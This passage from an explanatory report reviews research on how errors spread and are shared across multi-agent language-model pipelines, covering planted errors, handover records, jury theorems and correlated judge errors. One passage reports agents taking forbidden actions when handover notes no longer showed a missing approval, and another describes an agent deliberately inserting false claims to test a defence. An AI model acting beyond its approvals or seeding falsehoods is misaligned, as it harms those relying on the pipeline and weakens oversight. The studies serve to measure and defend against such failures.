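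The measures also miss different things. Singh and Pawar count only planted errors, so their survival rate doesn't change if the writer invents supply chain disruptions to explain a cost increase. An average over all claims is little help in telling whether a particular error reached the end of the pipeline. The results conflict less than they appear to, since about 39% of the planted errors didn't survive to the final report even without checks. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe a test with planted errors, but report no separate results for it.

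### Errors that circulate

In a chain, each agent normally handles a claim once. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) studied six agents that read one another's answers over five rounds. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max and answered 1,317 factual questions, many about common misconceptions.

Repeated exchange alone did not increase the hallucination rate. In undisturbed runs, the rate was 0.6% in both the first and fifth rounds. When one agent inserted false claims, the rate rose from 8.2% to 14.6%. When a verifier was biased towards accepting false claims, it rose from 8.9% to 16.4%.

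Jamshidi describes this spread with a reproduction number, like the one used for infectious diseases:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} P_{ij}$$

Here N is the number of agents and P_ij is the modelled probability that agent i adopts a false claim from agent j. If R is above 1, a false claim leads on average to more than one further adoption. R was 0.34 in undisturbed runs, 1.04 with one agent inserting false claims and 1.21 with the biased verifier. The hallucination rate also depended on how the agents were connected. With planted errors, it was 9.1% when the agents formed a ring and 13.9% when a few well-connected agents linked the others.

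The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful because some of the tables are inconsistent. One gives a hallucination rate of 1.8% for undisturbed runs instead of 0.6%. Another lists a growth factor of 1.28 for hallucinations when one agent inserted false claims, although a rise from 8.2% to 14.6% is a factor of 1.78. The tables consistently show that planted errors grew and that undisturbed runs stayed roughly level or improved.

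Jamshidi's defence gives less weight to agents that have hallucinated more, checks claims externally and temporarily excludes the worst agents. It reduced the hallucination rate under attack from 11.8% to 7.2%. External checking alone reduced it to 8.9%, most of the improvement. The verifier's reliability therefore limits how reliable the defence can be, and a biased verifier also made errors grow fastest.

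### Sending the evidence status with the claim

Cao and Dou tried to preserve the basis for each claim instead of checking the claim at every handover. They started with claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor contradicted, and passed each one through five agents running on small open models with four to eight billion parameters. In the basic version, the agents passed on only text. In another version, each claim came with a record of its support status, source, evidence and previous handovers, and the agents had to return both in a fixed format.

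The table shows the results after the fifth agent. "Unsupported content" is the average share of factual statements in the final text that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supports.

| Pipeline | Same meaning as the original | Unsupported content |
|---|---|---|
| One model throughout, text only | 62.7% | 31.1% |
| One model throughout, with record | 97.0% | 2.1% |
| Five different models, text only | 31.3% | 59.0% |
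| Five different models, with record | 95.7% | 2.9% |

The system limits propagation by keeping agents from adding to a claim or changing its meaning, and by letting later agents see that the claim has no support. The list of handovers should also make it easier to find where an error began. The system doesn't verify or block claims, and the record doesn't make a claim better supported.

It is less clear which part of the system produced the improvement. Agents with records filled in a field for the claim, which encourages copying, while those without records wrote summaries, which encourages rewording. In the mixed pipeline, every output from the first three agents kept the original meaning, as expected if they were mostly copying. Cao and Dou did not test the parts separately, so the fixed format may account for much of the improvement, even without the evidence record. Copying would also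 be of limited use in the web-page chain, where the interpretation agent has to add something that isn't already in the counts.

Some records were also damaged along the way. In the mixed pipeline, the fourth agent, which ran on Mistral 7B, returned only 64.6% of them complete. The fifth returned 99.9% complete, but the test compared its output with the record it had received, so this doesn't mean it repaired the earlier damage.

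Sun and colleagues provide better evidence that a record can change what the next agent does. They took 64 handover notes, most of which no longer made clear that a missing approval ruled out an action, and added four items: an explicit stop label, the missing condition, the person responsible and a permitted alternative. The share of runs in which the next agent recognised the restriction rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The stop label mattered most for recognition, which was 40.6% without it but stayed above 90% when any one of the other items was left out.

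For the trust claim in the web-page report, a similar record might read "do not present as a finding; no measure of trust; ask the research team; describe the purchase rates only". The effect may be weaker for analytical claims, because evidence is more complicated than an approval, which has either been given or not.

Sun and colleagues also tried leaving the notes as they were and telling the next agent to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, almost as low as with the full record. But the notes were still damaged, so another agent that read them without this instruction could make the same mistake.

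## Why can several agents agree and all be wrong?

A claim seems safer when several agents have separately checked and accepted it than when only one agent has checked it, but the sound mathematical argument for this depends on conditions that analytical pipelines rarely meet. The French mathematician Condorcet published the argument in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out its two conditions. All voters must have the same probability of being right, which must be above one half, and whether one voter is right must not affect the chance that another is. Under these conditions, an odd-numbered group becomes more reliable as it grows, and its probability of being right approaches 100%. If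 each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three is right about 90% of the time, and among nine about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to about 35% with three voters.

The agents in the web-page chain don't vote on claims. The claim about trust began as the interpretation agent's guess, which the writing agent and the reviewer only passed on. The extraction and calculation agents had already finished, so at most three of the five agents endorsed it.

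Agents that answer the same question separately come closer to Condorcet's jury. But Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that votes can be dependent even when the voters don't influence each other. Jurors who vote in secret after hearing the same dishonest witness will tend to make the same mistake, and so will agents that read the same faulty document.

### What a second opinion adds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a second opinion exactly. Suppose two agents each judge whether a claim is supported. Each is right with probability a, whether or not the claim really is supported, and r is the correlation between their errors. They are both right with probability a² + ra(1 − a) and both wrong with probability (1 − a)² + ra(1 − a). If both answer "supported", the odds that the claim is supported (S) become:

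$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{both say supported})}{P(\text{not } S \mid \text{both say supported})} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{a^2 + r\,a(1-a)}{(1-a)^2 + r\,a(1-a)}$$

For two agents that are each right 80% of the time, this gives:

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Agreements that are right | A joint "supported" multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 94% | 16 |
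| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 86% | 6 |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 4 |

One agent's verdict of "supported" multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2). A second agent that agrees multiplies them by another 4 if its errors are independent of the first agent's, but by only 1.5 if the error correlation is 0.5. An agent that simply repeats the first leaves the odds unchanged. As errors become more correlated, agreement becomes less informative but more common, rising from 68% of claims when errors are independent to 100% when they are fully shared.

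The probability that a claim is supported after the check also depends on how likely it was to be supported beforehand. If only one in five claims of a certain kind has support, two independent "supported" verdicts raise the probability from 20% to 80%. It rises to 60% if the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 50% if they share all their errors. Explanations such as the trust claim may well have support about this rarely.

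### Where shared errors come from

Agents can make the same mistake for several reasons, and using different models helps with only some of them.

| Common cause | Web-page example | Effect of using a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Two copies of a model both explain the result by trust | Removes errors peculiar to that model |
| Overlapping training data | Different models have all read that good design builds trust | Helps only where the models learned different things |
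| Same flawed source | Every agent receives a misread purchase count | None, because the agents need the original data |
| Same prompt or framing | "Explain why the new page increased purchases" | Little, unless the new model questions the premise |
| Sight of another's answer | The reviewer reads the explanation before judging it | None by itself, because the reviewer still sees the answer |

Asking one model the same question again mostly reproduces that model's errors. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found that errors were most strongly correlated between repeated answers from one model, less so between related models, and least, though still considerably, between models from different developers.

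Overlapping training is harder to avoid because most developers use much the same public text and similar methods. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors among LLM judges. Shared knowledge doesn't fully explain why models agree. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each. No answer was right, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. Kappa corrects for how often each model chooses each letter, so the models must have reacted similarly to the same strings rather than merely shared a tendency to choose one letter.

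The evidence on prompts is more limited. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, barely changed the correlation between the models' errors. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it. But all nine models received the same version of the prompt each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether giving them different prompts would make their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues did mix two prompt styles, and on their main dataset judges with different styles shared errors just as much as judges with the same style. Both styles were neutral, however, whereas a request to explain why the new page increased purchases already contains the unsupported claim.

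Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue for comparing whole configurations, including instructions, memory, tools and past interactions, although they tested models without these additions. This is sensible for a pipeline because two agents from different developers that both depend on one extraction agent can have less independent evidence than two copies of one model that search for data separately.

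### When everyone sees the same evidence

Adding more agents to a panel cannot correct for a flawed source that they all share. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, contrast jurors who each contribute new evidence with jurors who all hear the same evidence in court. When jurors share the same evidence, the majority's probability of being right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows. Evidence is misleading if even an ideal interpreter would draw the wrong conclusion from it, for instance because the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. If the evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, even a very large jury of competent people will be right only about 90% of the time.

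Shared evidence lowers the limit that a majority's accuracy approaches as the jury grows. In earlier models where some jurors follow an opinion leader, that accuracy still approaches 100%, though more slowly than with independent votes, provided the votes are not too strongly correlated.

Suppose the extraction agent misreads the 48 buyers on the new page as 68. The purchase rate becomes 17%, and the gap grows to seven percentage points, about 2.9 times its standard error. Every competent statistical agent that works from this count would find a significant difference, and using better models would not change that. A weaker agent that reread the original counts could find the mistake.

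Some claims are misleading even when the data are correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that people who are usually right can be wrong most of the time about particular kinds of question. If agents are right about 90% of ordinary claims but only 40% of tricky ones, and one claim in five is tricky, each agent is right 80% of the time overall. If their errors are independent within each kind of claim, a majority of three is right about 85% of the time. A very large panel is right about almost every ordinary claim and wrong about almost every tricky one, so its accuracy falls back to about 80%, the same as a single agent's. The size of the majority would still help identify tricky claims, since votes would split about 60 to 40 on them and 90 to 10 on ordinary ones. If nine agents in ten were wrong about tricky claims, both kinds would split about 90 to 10, and the size of the majority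 would no longer distinguish them.

### The effective number of independent opinions

Researchers often express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of opinions. For n equally accurate agents with independent errors, the variance of the panel's average error is a(1 − a)/n. If every pair of agents has an error correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel's average is then only as precise as that of a smaller independent panel, whose size is:

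$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With a correlation r of 0.5, three agents are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten to 1.8, and a hundred to 1.98. When r is positive, the equivalent number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and the 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, were equivalent to about 2.6.

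The formula assumes that all pairs of agents are equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula compares the variances of ordinary error rates directly only if every agent's errors have the same variance. For right-or-wrong verdicts, that normally means the agents must be equally accurate, so a panel of one excellent agent and several poor ones doesn't meet this condition.

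Hossain and colleagues also stress that the effective number does not predict how often a majority is right. For example, two panels might each have three agents with 80% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.5 between pairs, which gives both panels an effective number of 1.5. In the first panel, all three agents copy a single verdict half of the time and judge independently otherwise, and the majority is right 84.8% of the time. In the second, errors are correlated because some claims are much harder than others. If difficulty varies as in Liu's model, described below, the majority is right 81.6% of the time. The results differ because errors cluster differently across all three agents, even though the correlation between pairs is the same.

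The effective number can rise even as a panel gets worse. Hossain and colleagues constructed such a case by reversing the reference labels of some response pairs, to imitate a failure concentrated in judges that are swayed by the order of the responses. With a fifth of the labels reversed, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But only 79% of the decisions with the strongest agreement were right, compared with 90% when a twentieth of the labels were reversed. The judges' votes never changed, so the result shows that the effective number can be misleading, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

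### The shared-error floor

On a yes-or-no question, two agents that are both wrong always agree. Questions with many possible answers are safer because wrong agents may give different answers, which shows that at least one of them is wrong. The remaining risk depends on how often they give the same wrong answer.

Tieman and Markou measure how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one of them is wrong. They correct for chance using how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question, so a mistake that nearly every model makes counts largely as chance. The measure is therefore suited to finding pairs that are unusually alike, but it understates the risk that a whole panel shares an error.

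Liu calculates that risk directly. The shared-error floor is the probability that all M agents, answering separately, give the same wrong answer. It is a floor because even a rule that accepts only unanimous answers lets these errors through:

$$\text{Floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

- The average accuracy of the agents is a, so the first factor of the product, 1 − a, is the probability that the first agent is wrong.
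- The correlation between errors is ρ (written r above), which determines k. Liu assumes that correlation comes from differences in difficulty. When ρ is high, k is small, and most problems are either easy for every agent or hard for every agent.
- Each further factor is the probability that one more agent is wrong, given that all the previous ones were. The whole product is the probability that every agent is wrong.
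- The shared-misconception rate, s, is the probability that a wrong agent gives the particular wrong answer that other wrong agents also tend to give. All M agents must do so, hence s to the power of M.

Three agents with a = 0.8 and s = 0.8 are all wrong on 0.8% of items when ρ is near 0, because every factor is 0.2. They share the same wrong answer in 0.8³, or 51%, of those cases, so the floor on unanimous wrong answers is about 0.4% of items. When ρ = 0.5, k is 1 and the factors are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.73. All three agents are then wrong on 8.8% of items, and the floor is about 4.5%. The share of unanimous answers that are wrong rises from 0.8% to 6.3%. On a yes-or-no question, s is 1 because there is only one wrong answer, so the floor would be 8.8%.

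Liu compared the formula with the answers of a four-model panel on seven benchmarks. The basic version of the formula assumes one shared wrong answer. A second version allows several, with shares s₁, s₂, …, and replaces sᴹ with the sum s₁ᴹ + s₂ᴹ + ⋯.

| Benchmark | Problems | Measured floor | Predicted, one shared wrong answer | Predicted, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
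| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 198 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge, multiple choice) | 1,000 | 14.3% | 41.1% | 15.5% |

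The second version has an average error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for the first. Nearly all of this improvement comes from MMLU-Pro, one of the seven benchmarks. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro result to allowing several wrong answers, but that adds terms to the sum, which can only raise the predicted floor. The drop from 41.1% to 15.5% must therefore come from a lower estimate of how often wrong agents choose the most common wrong answer.

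The close fit is also weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because Liu measured a, ρ and s on the same benchmarks. Predictions of the accuracy of the panel's most common answer were about as good in a stricter test, which took the pattern of wrong answers from the other six benchmarks. The two AIME sets provide little evidence about the floor, since observing no shared errors in 30 problems is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. Liu describes the floor as near zero in mathematics and higher in science, but it was higher on OlympiadBench than on GPQA, and the formula predicted only about half of it.

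Liu examined all six GPQA problems on which the panel was unanimously wrong. In two of them, the answer was right but the grader failed to recognise its format. In each of the other four, the models made the same assumption. In one, all four models calculated that a particle in an accelerator made 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536, because they set up the calculation the same way. In another, they gave an energy per mole where the reference gave the same quantity per gram, which is arguably a difference of units and not an error in chemistry. Agents that all treat any higher purchase rate as an effect of the new page could similarly agree on an over-interpretation.

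### Why the agreement rate is not enough

Suppose two agents agree on 84% of yes-or-no claims. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 86% of their shared answers are right. If each is right 91% of the time and their errors are independent, 99% of their shared answers are right. If each is right only 9% of the time, again with independent errors, they agree just as often, but nearly all of their shared answers are wrong.

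With three or more agents, statistical methods can estimate each agent's accuracy from the pattern of agreements. The standard method, Dawid-Skene, assumes that agents' errors are independent given the correct answer, but that independence is in doubt here. When Kohli applied it to the nine judges, it was right on 70.7% of items, slightly less than majority vote (72.0%). Asking the agents how confident they are doesn't solve the problem either. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that when errors are correlated, no rule based only on the models' own signals can reliably distinguish a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one.

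Agreement can therefore raise the probability that a claim is correct, but how much depends on the correlation between the agents' errors, which cannot be determined from agreement alone. Measuring that correlation requires claims whose correct verdict is already known. Liu estimates that a few hundred labelled problems are enough, but they must come from the domain in which the panel will be used. The web-page company would need past tests whose conclusions an analyst has checked against the original counts.

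## How often do models share errors, and when is their agreement informative?

Several research groups have measured how often models err together on questions with known answers. Their figures are hard to compare because some count how often two wrong models give the same answer, others correlate the sizes of errors, and others compare how much models agree with each other and with people. Most of the evidence comes from exam questions and forecasts. Only one of the studies below, on mathematics tutoring, asked models to interpret what someone had done.

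### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the most models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models) and Hugging Face's (349 models). For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

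Choosing models from different companies helped only to a limited extent. Other things being equal, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2.2 percentage points on HELM and 6.6 points on Hugging Face. On HELM, accuracy made a larger difference than company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average models on HELM, and 5 points more often on Hugging Face. Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them.

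They conclude that models converge in their errors as they improve. More accurate models might also match more often when wrong because they miss only the hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, because every model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong in the same way. Even if models converge, better models can still share fewer errors in total. If two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and match on 60% of those, they share an error on 12% of all questions. If they are both wrong on 5% and match on 74% of those, they share an error on less than 4%.

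Shared errors can also lead a reviewing agent in a pipeline to accept wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate tended to be larger for models from the same company as the grader.

Newer models show similar overlap on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may be somewhat inflated, because it is unclear whether it includes questions that only one model got wrong, where agreement is always 100%.

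A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Voting would help someone who had to pick a model blindly, because the average model scored 74.6% and the vote beat 11 of the 15. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. Shared errors still cause a large loss in accuracy, since a majority of 15 independent models averaging 74.6% would be right about 98% of the time.

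They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively know the answers. This doesn't follow, because with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of questions.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions themselves. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and others concerned court rulings issued after the models were trained. One had a contradictory answer option, "thirty percent (10%)". The missing document most resembles what happens in a pipeline, where every agent after the first may lack the same evidence.

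### Correlated forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for shared errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all fairly old models by now. The models estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are in effect one forecaster with some noise.

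The figure is much weaker evidence than it appears, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two programs each pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast, and half of the questions resolve as yes. The forecasts have nothing in common, but both errors are negative or zero whenever the outcome is yes and positive or zero whenever it is no. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of each program's forecasts is about 0.083, so the errors have a correlation of:

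$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{outcome})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{outcome}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{forecast})} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.083} = 0.75$$

A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved as yes and as no would remove the problem. Spiro notes that earlier research found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

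Spiro's other results are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points, since errors in the same direction don't cancel.

### Voting when nobody can check the answer

The experiments by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether any way of combining answers could overcome shared errors. Five open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, each answered every question 25 times. The questions were all yes-or-no or true-or-false, and covered general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. The researchers compared five rules:

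- The majority vote takes the most common answer.
- Two rules use the models' stated confidence, either taking the most confident answer or giving confident answers more weight.
- A fourth rule gives more weight to answers that the models expect to be popular.
- The "surprisingly popular" rule takes the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

The last rule can work when a minority knows the right answer. In the standard example, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 80% wrongly say yes, but on average people predict that 92% will. The rule chooses "no" because it gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%. The language models rarely had such an informed minority.

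No rule consistently did better than a single answer. Taking the majority of one model's 25 answers changed its accuracy by between −0.1 and +5.9 percentage points on 100 factual questions, and by between −3.1 and +1.6 points on the expert questions, depending on the model. With so few questions, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. Resampling was also unlikely to help much because the models' answers barely varied. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

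All the rules performed at chance level on the forecasting questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call this the clearest negative test, but it is a poor test of shared errors because if each model is right only half of the time, a majority vote will be too, even if the errors are independent. Their experiment with random strings is more direct evidence of a common tendency, since some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance although no answer was right.

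The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be very hard. The paper reports 5.7% accuracy on them (2 of 35), whereas guessing would get about half right. The way the questions were selected could explain this. If the exam's makers admitted only questions that existing models failed, a yes-or-no question would have got in only when those models preferred the wrong answer, and other models with similar errors would score far below 50%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe the questions only as expert-level and give no admission rule, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

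Even with such a filter, the low score would be evidence of shared errors, because the filter would push a new model below 50% only if that model tended to fail on the same questions as the models used for filtering. But the 35 questions would be a collection of known failures, so they could not show how often models share errors on ordinary questions.

### Agreement of a model with itself

A pipeline may also ask one model the same question many times and treat a stable answer as reliable. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers collected by 53 people on a graduate computing course from three sizes of the 2025 GPT-4.1 model family. The questions came from GPQA, the graduate science test, here with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. For each question, Ding measured what share of 50 answers matched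 the most common one, then compared that share with whether the most common answer was right.

More agreement went with more correct answers, but weakly. The rank correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. It was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every comparison. On GPQA, high agreement was much more informative for some models than for others. The last column below is calculated from the overall error rates that Ding reports.

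| Model | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | about 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | about 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | about 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | about 65% |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of these models, but 48% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%. It repeated its answers more than GPT-4.1 mini did but wasn't right more often. Ding found a similar pattern in newer Claude models, in a small check of 48 questions. Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

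Part of the agreement reflected the position of an option rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same answer across all the orders for only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. Shuffling the options is an easy way to expose this false stability. Ding also notes that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so some answers counted as errors may not be errors.

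Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the same data to study why wrong answers agree. They used some of a model's runs to estimate how likely it was to give each wrong answer to a question. They then simulated independent draws with those probabilities and compared the resulting agreement with that in another run. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the wrong agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. If a model tends to give a particular wrong answer to a question, asking it 50 times mainly measures how strong that tendency is.

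### Agreement on an interpretation

Cohn and colleagues' study of mathematics tutoring is the closest test of the kind of claim an interpretation agent makes. The models had to explain why a pupil had gone wrong, much as the agent in the web-page example has to explain why purchases were higher. They could choose from six labels: uncertainty, numbers taken from another problem, the wrong operation, a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out the right method, or "not applicable" if the dialogue didn't contain enough information.

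As the opening section described, the models agreed with each other (kappa .755 to .781) more than each agreed with the experts' agreed verdict (.524 to .597). Taking a majority vote of the three models didn't help, since its kappa with the experts was .568, slightly lower than that of the best single model. A stronger model didn't help either, as a newer Gemini model with the maximum amount of reasoning reached .594.

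Whatever label the experts chose, the models' most common mistake was to diagnose a conceptual gap. They did this in 61% of the cases that the experts considered slips, although there were only six such pupils. The experts used "not applicable" for 21 of the 100 excerpts, but each model used it for only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, a pupil correctly stated that 6 divided by 2 is 3 and began the next step before the recording became unclear. The experts made no diagnosis, but all three models reported a conceptual gap. The models agreed on an unsupported inference because they explained something that the evidence left open.

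There are two reasons not to read too much into the size of the gap. The two experts initially disagreed on 29 of the excerpts, and their agreement (kappa = .588) was about the same as that between the models and the final verdict. A third expert might have agreed with that verdict no better than the models did. The study also deliberately included many excerpts from categories that are hard to tell apart, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary tutoring sessions.

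The method may also have raised agreement between the models. All three received the same prompt and 17 worked examples, which could have led them to label in similar ways. Each model's label was also the majority of three runs, which removes some random variation. But the experts used the same codebook as the models, so it can't alone explain why the models agreed more with each other than with the experts.

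The codebook might still explain part of the error. Raters had to check the categories in a fixed order and choose the first that fit, with "conceptual gap" before both "slip" and "not applicable". A model that accepts "conceptual gap" slightly too easily would therefore stop before reaching the other two. The order can't be the whole explanation, because the models also chose "conceptual gap" when an earlier category was right. Repeating the study with different prompt wording, examples and category order would show how much of the agreement comes from the instructions.

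### Panels that choose better answers

The strongest evidence that agreement can be informative comes from Liu, whose formula for shared errors appeared in the previous section. In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem. The usual resampling method chooses the most common of the 12 answers. Liu instead had three models from other developers each solve the problem once, without seeing the 12 solutions, and chose the solution that matched most of their answers. A second experiment used solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2.

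| Benchmark | Qwen, resampling | Qwen, panel | DeepSeek, resampling | DeepSeek, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 63.3% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 76.9% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.9% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| MATH-500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| GSM8K | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

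The panel never did worse than resampling. Its 20-point gain on AIME 2024 is only six problems out of 30, but it appeared with both sets of solutions. The panel also found a correct answer on that benchmark whenever the candidates included one. On GPQA, the gain was 2.6 points with Qwen's solutions, which could be chance, and 6.6 points with DeepSeek's, which probably isn't. Asking Qwen to score its own solutions did worse than resampling on most of the benchmarks.

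The panel may have done better only because its members were more accurate than Qwen on these problems. To equalize average accuracy, Liu also compared panels of different models with repeated answers from those same models. The mixed panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference was only −0.8 to +3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Diversity therefore showed a clear benefit in this comparison on only one set of 30 problems.

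The error correlations are similarly uneven. They averaged 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. But on three of the five benchmarks, errors were slightly less correlated within families than across them. Mixing model families is a reasonable default, but it doesn't guarantee more independent errors on a particular task.

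Labelled examples can make agreement more useful. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a small program to choose among the answers of three models with seven to eight billion parameters each. Its inputs were the similarity of the answers, the models' stated confidence, the apparent quality of the reasoning and which model wrote each answer. It chose correctly on 60.3% of the test questions, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. Removing similarity from a simpler version lowered its accuracy from 59.1% to 54.0%, a larger drop than removing any other input caused.

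Unlike a simple vote, the program can learn that agreement is more informative on some subjects than on others. However, it learned from about 3,200 questions with known answers and may do worse on other kinds of question. The paper also warrants some caution because one of its examples describes two models in a panel of three as the minority.

### Which tasks and panels favour agreement

To compare the results of Liu and Ding, the last column below divides the odds of a right answer when answers agree by the odds for all questions. This ratio is how many times as likely agreement is when the majority answer is right as when it is wrong, so a value of 1 would make agreement uninformative. Agreement means that all four models gave the same answer in Liu, and that at least 80% of one model's answers matched in Ding.

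| Source and test | Right overall | Right when they agree | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, MATH-500 | 95.6% | 99.5% | about 9 |
| Liu, GPQA | 36.9% | 76.9% | 5.7 |
| Liu, OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 92.5% | 4.5 |
| Liu, MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 70.2% | 2.8 |
| Liu, GSM8K | 97.3% | 98.5% | 1.8 |
| Ding, GPQA, GPT-4.1 mini step by step | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| Ding, GPQA, GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

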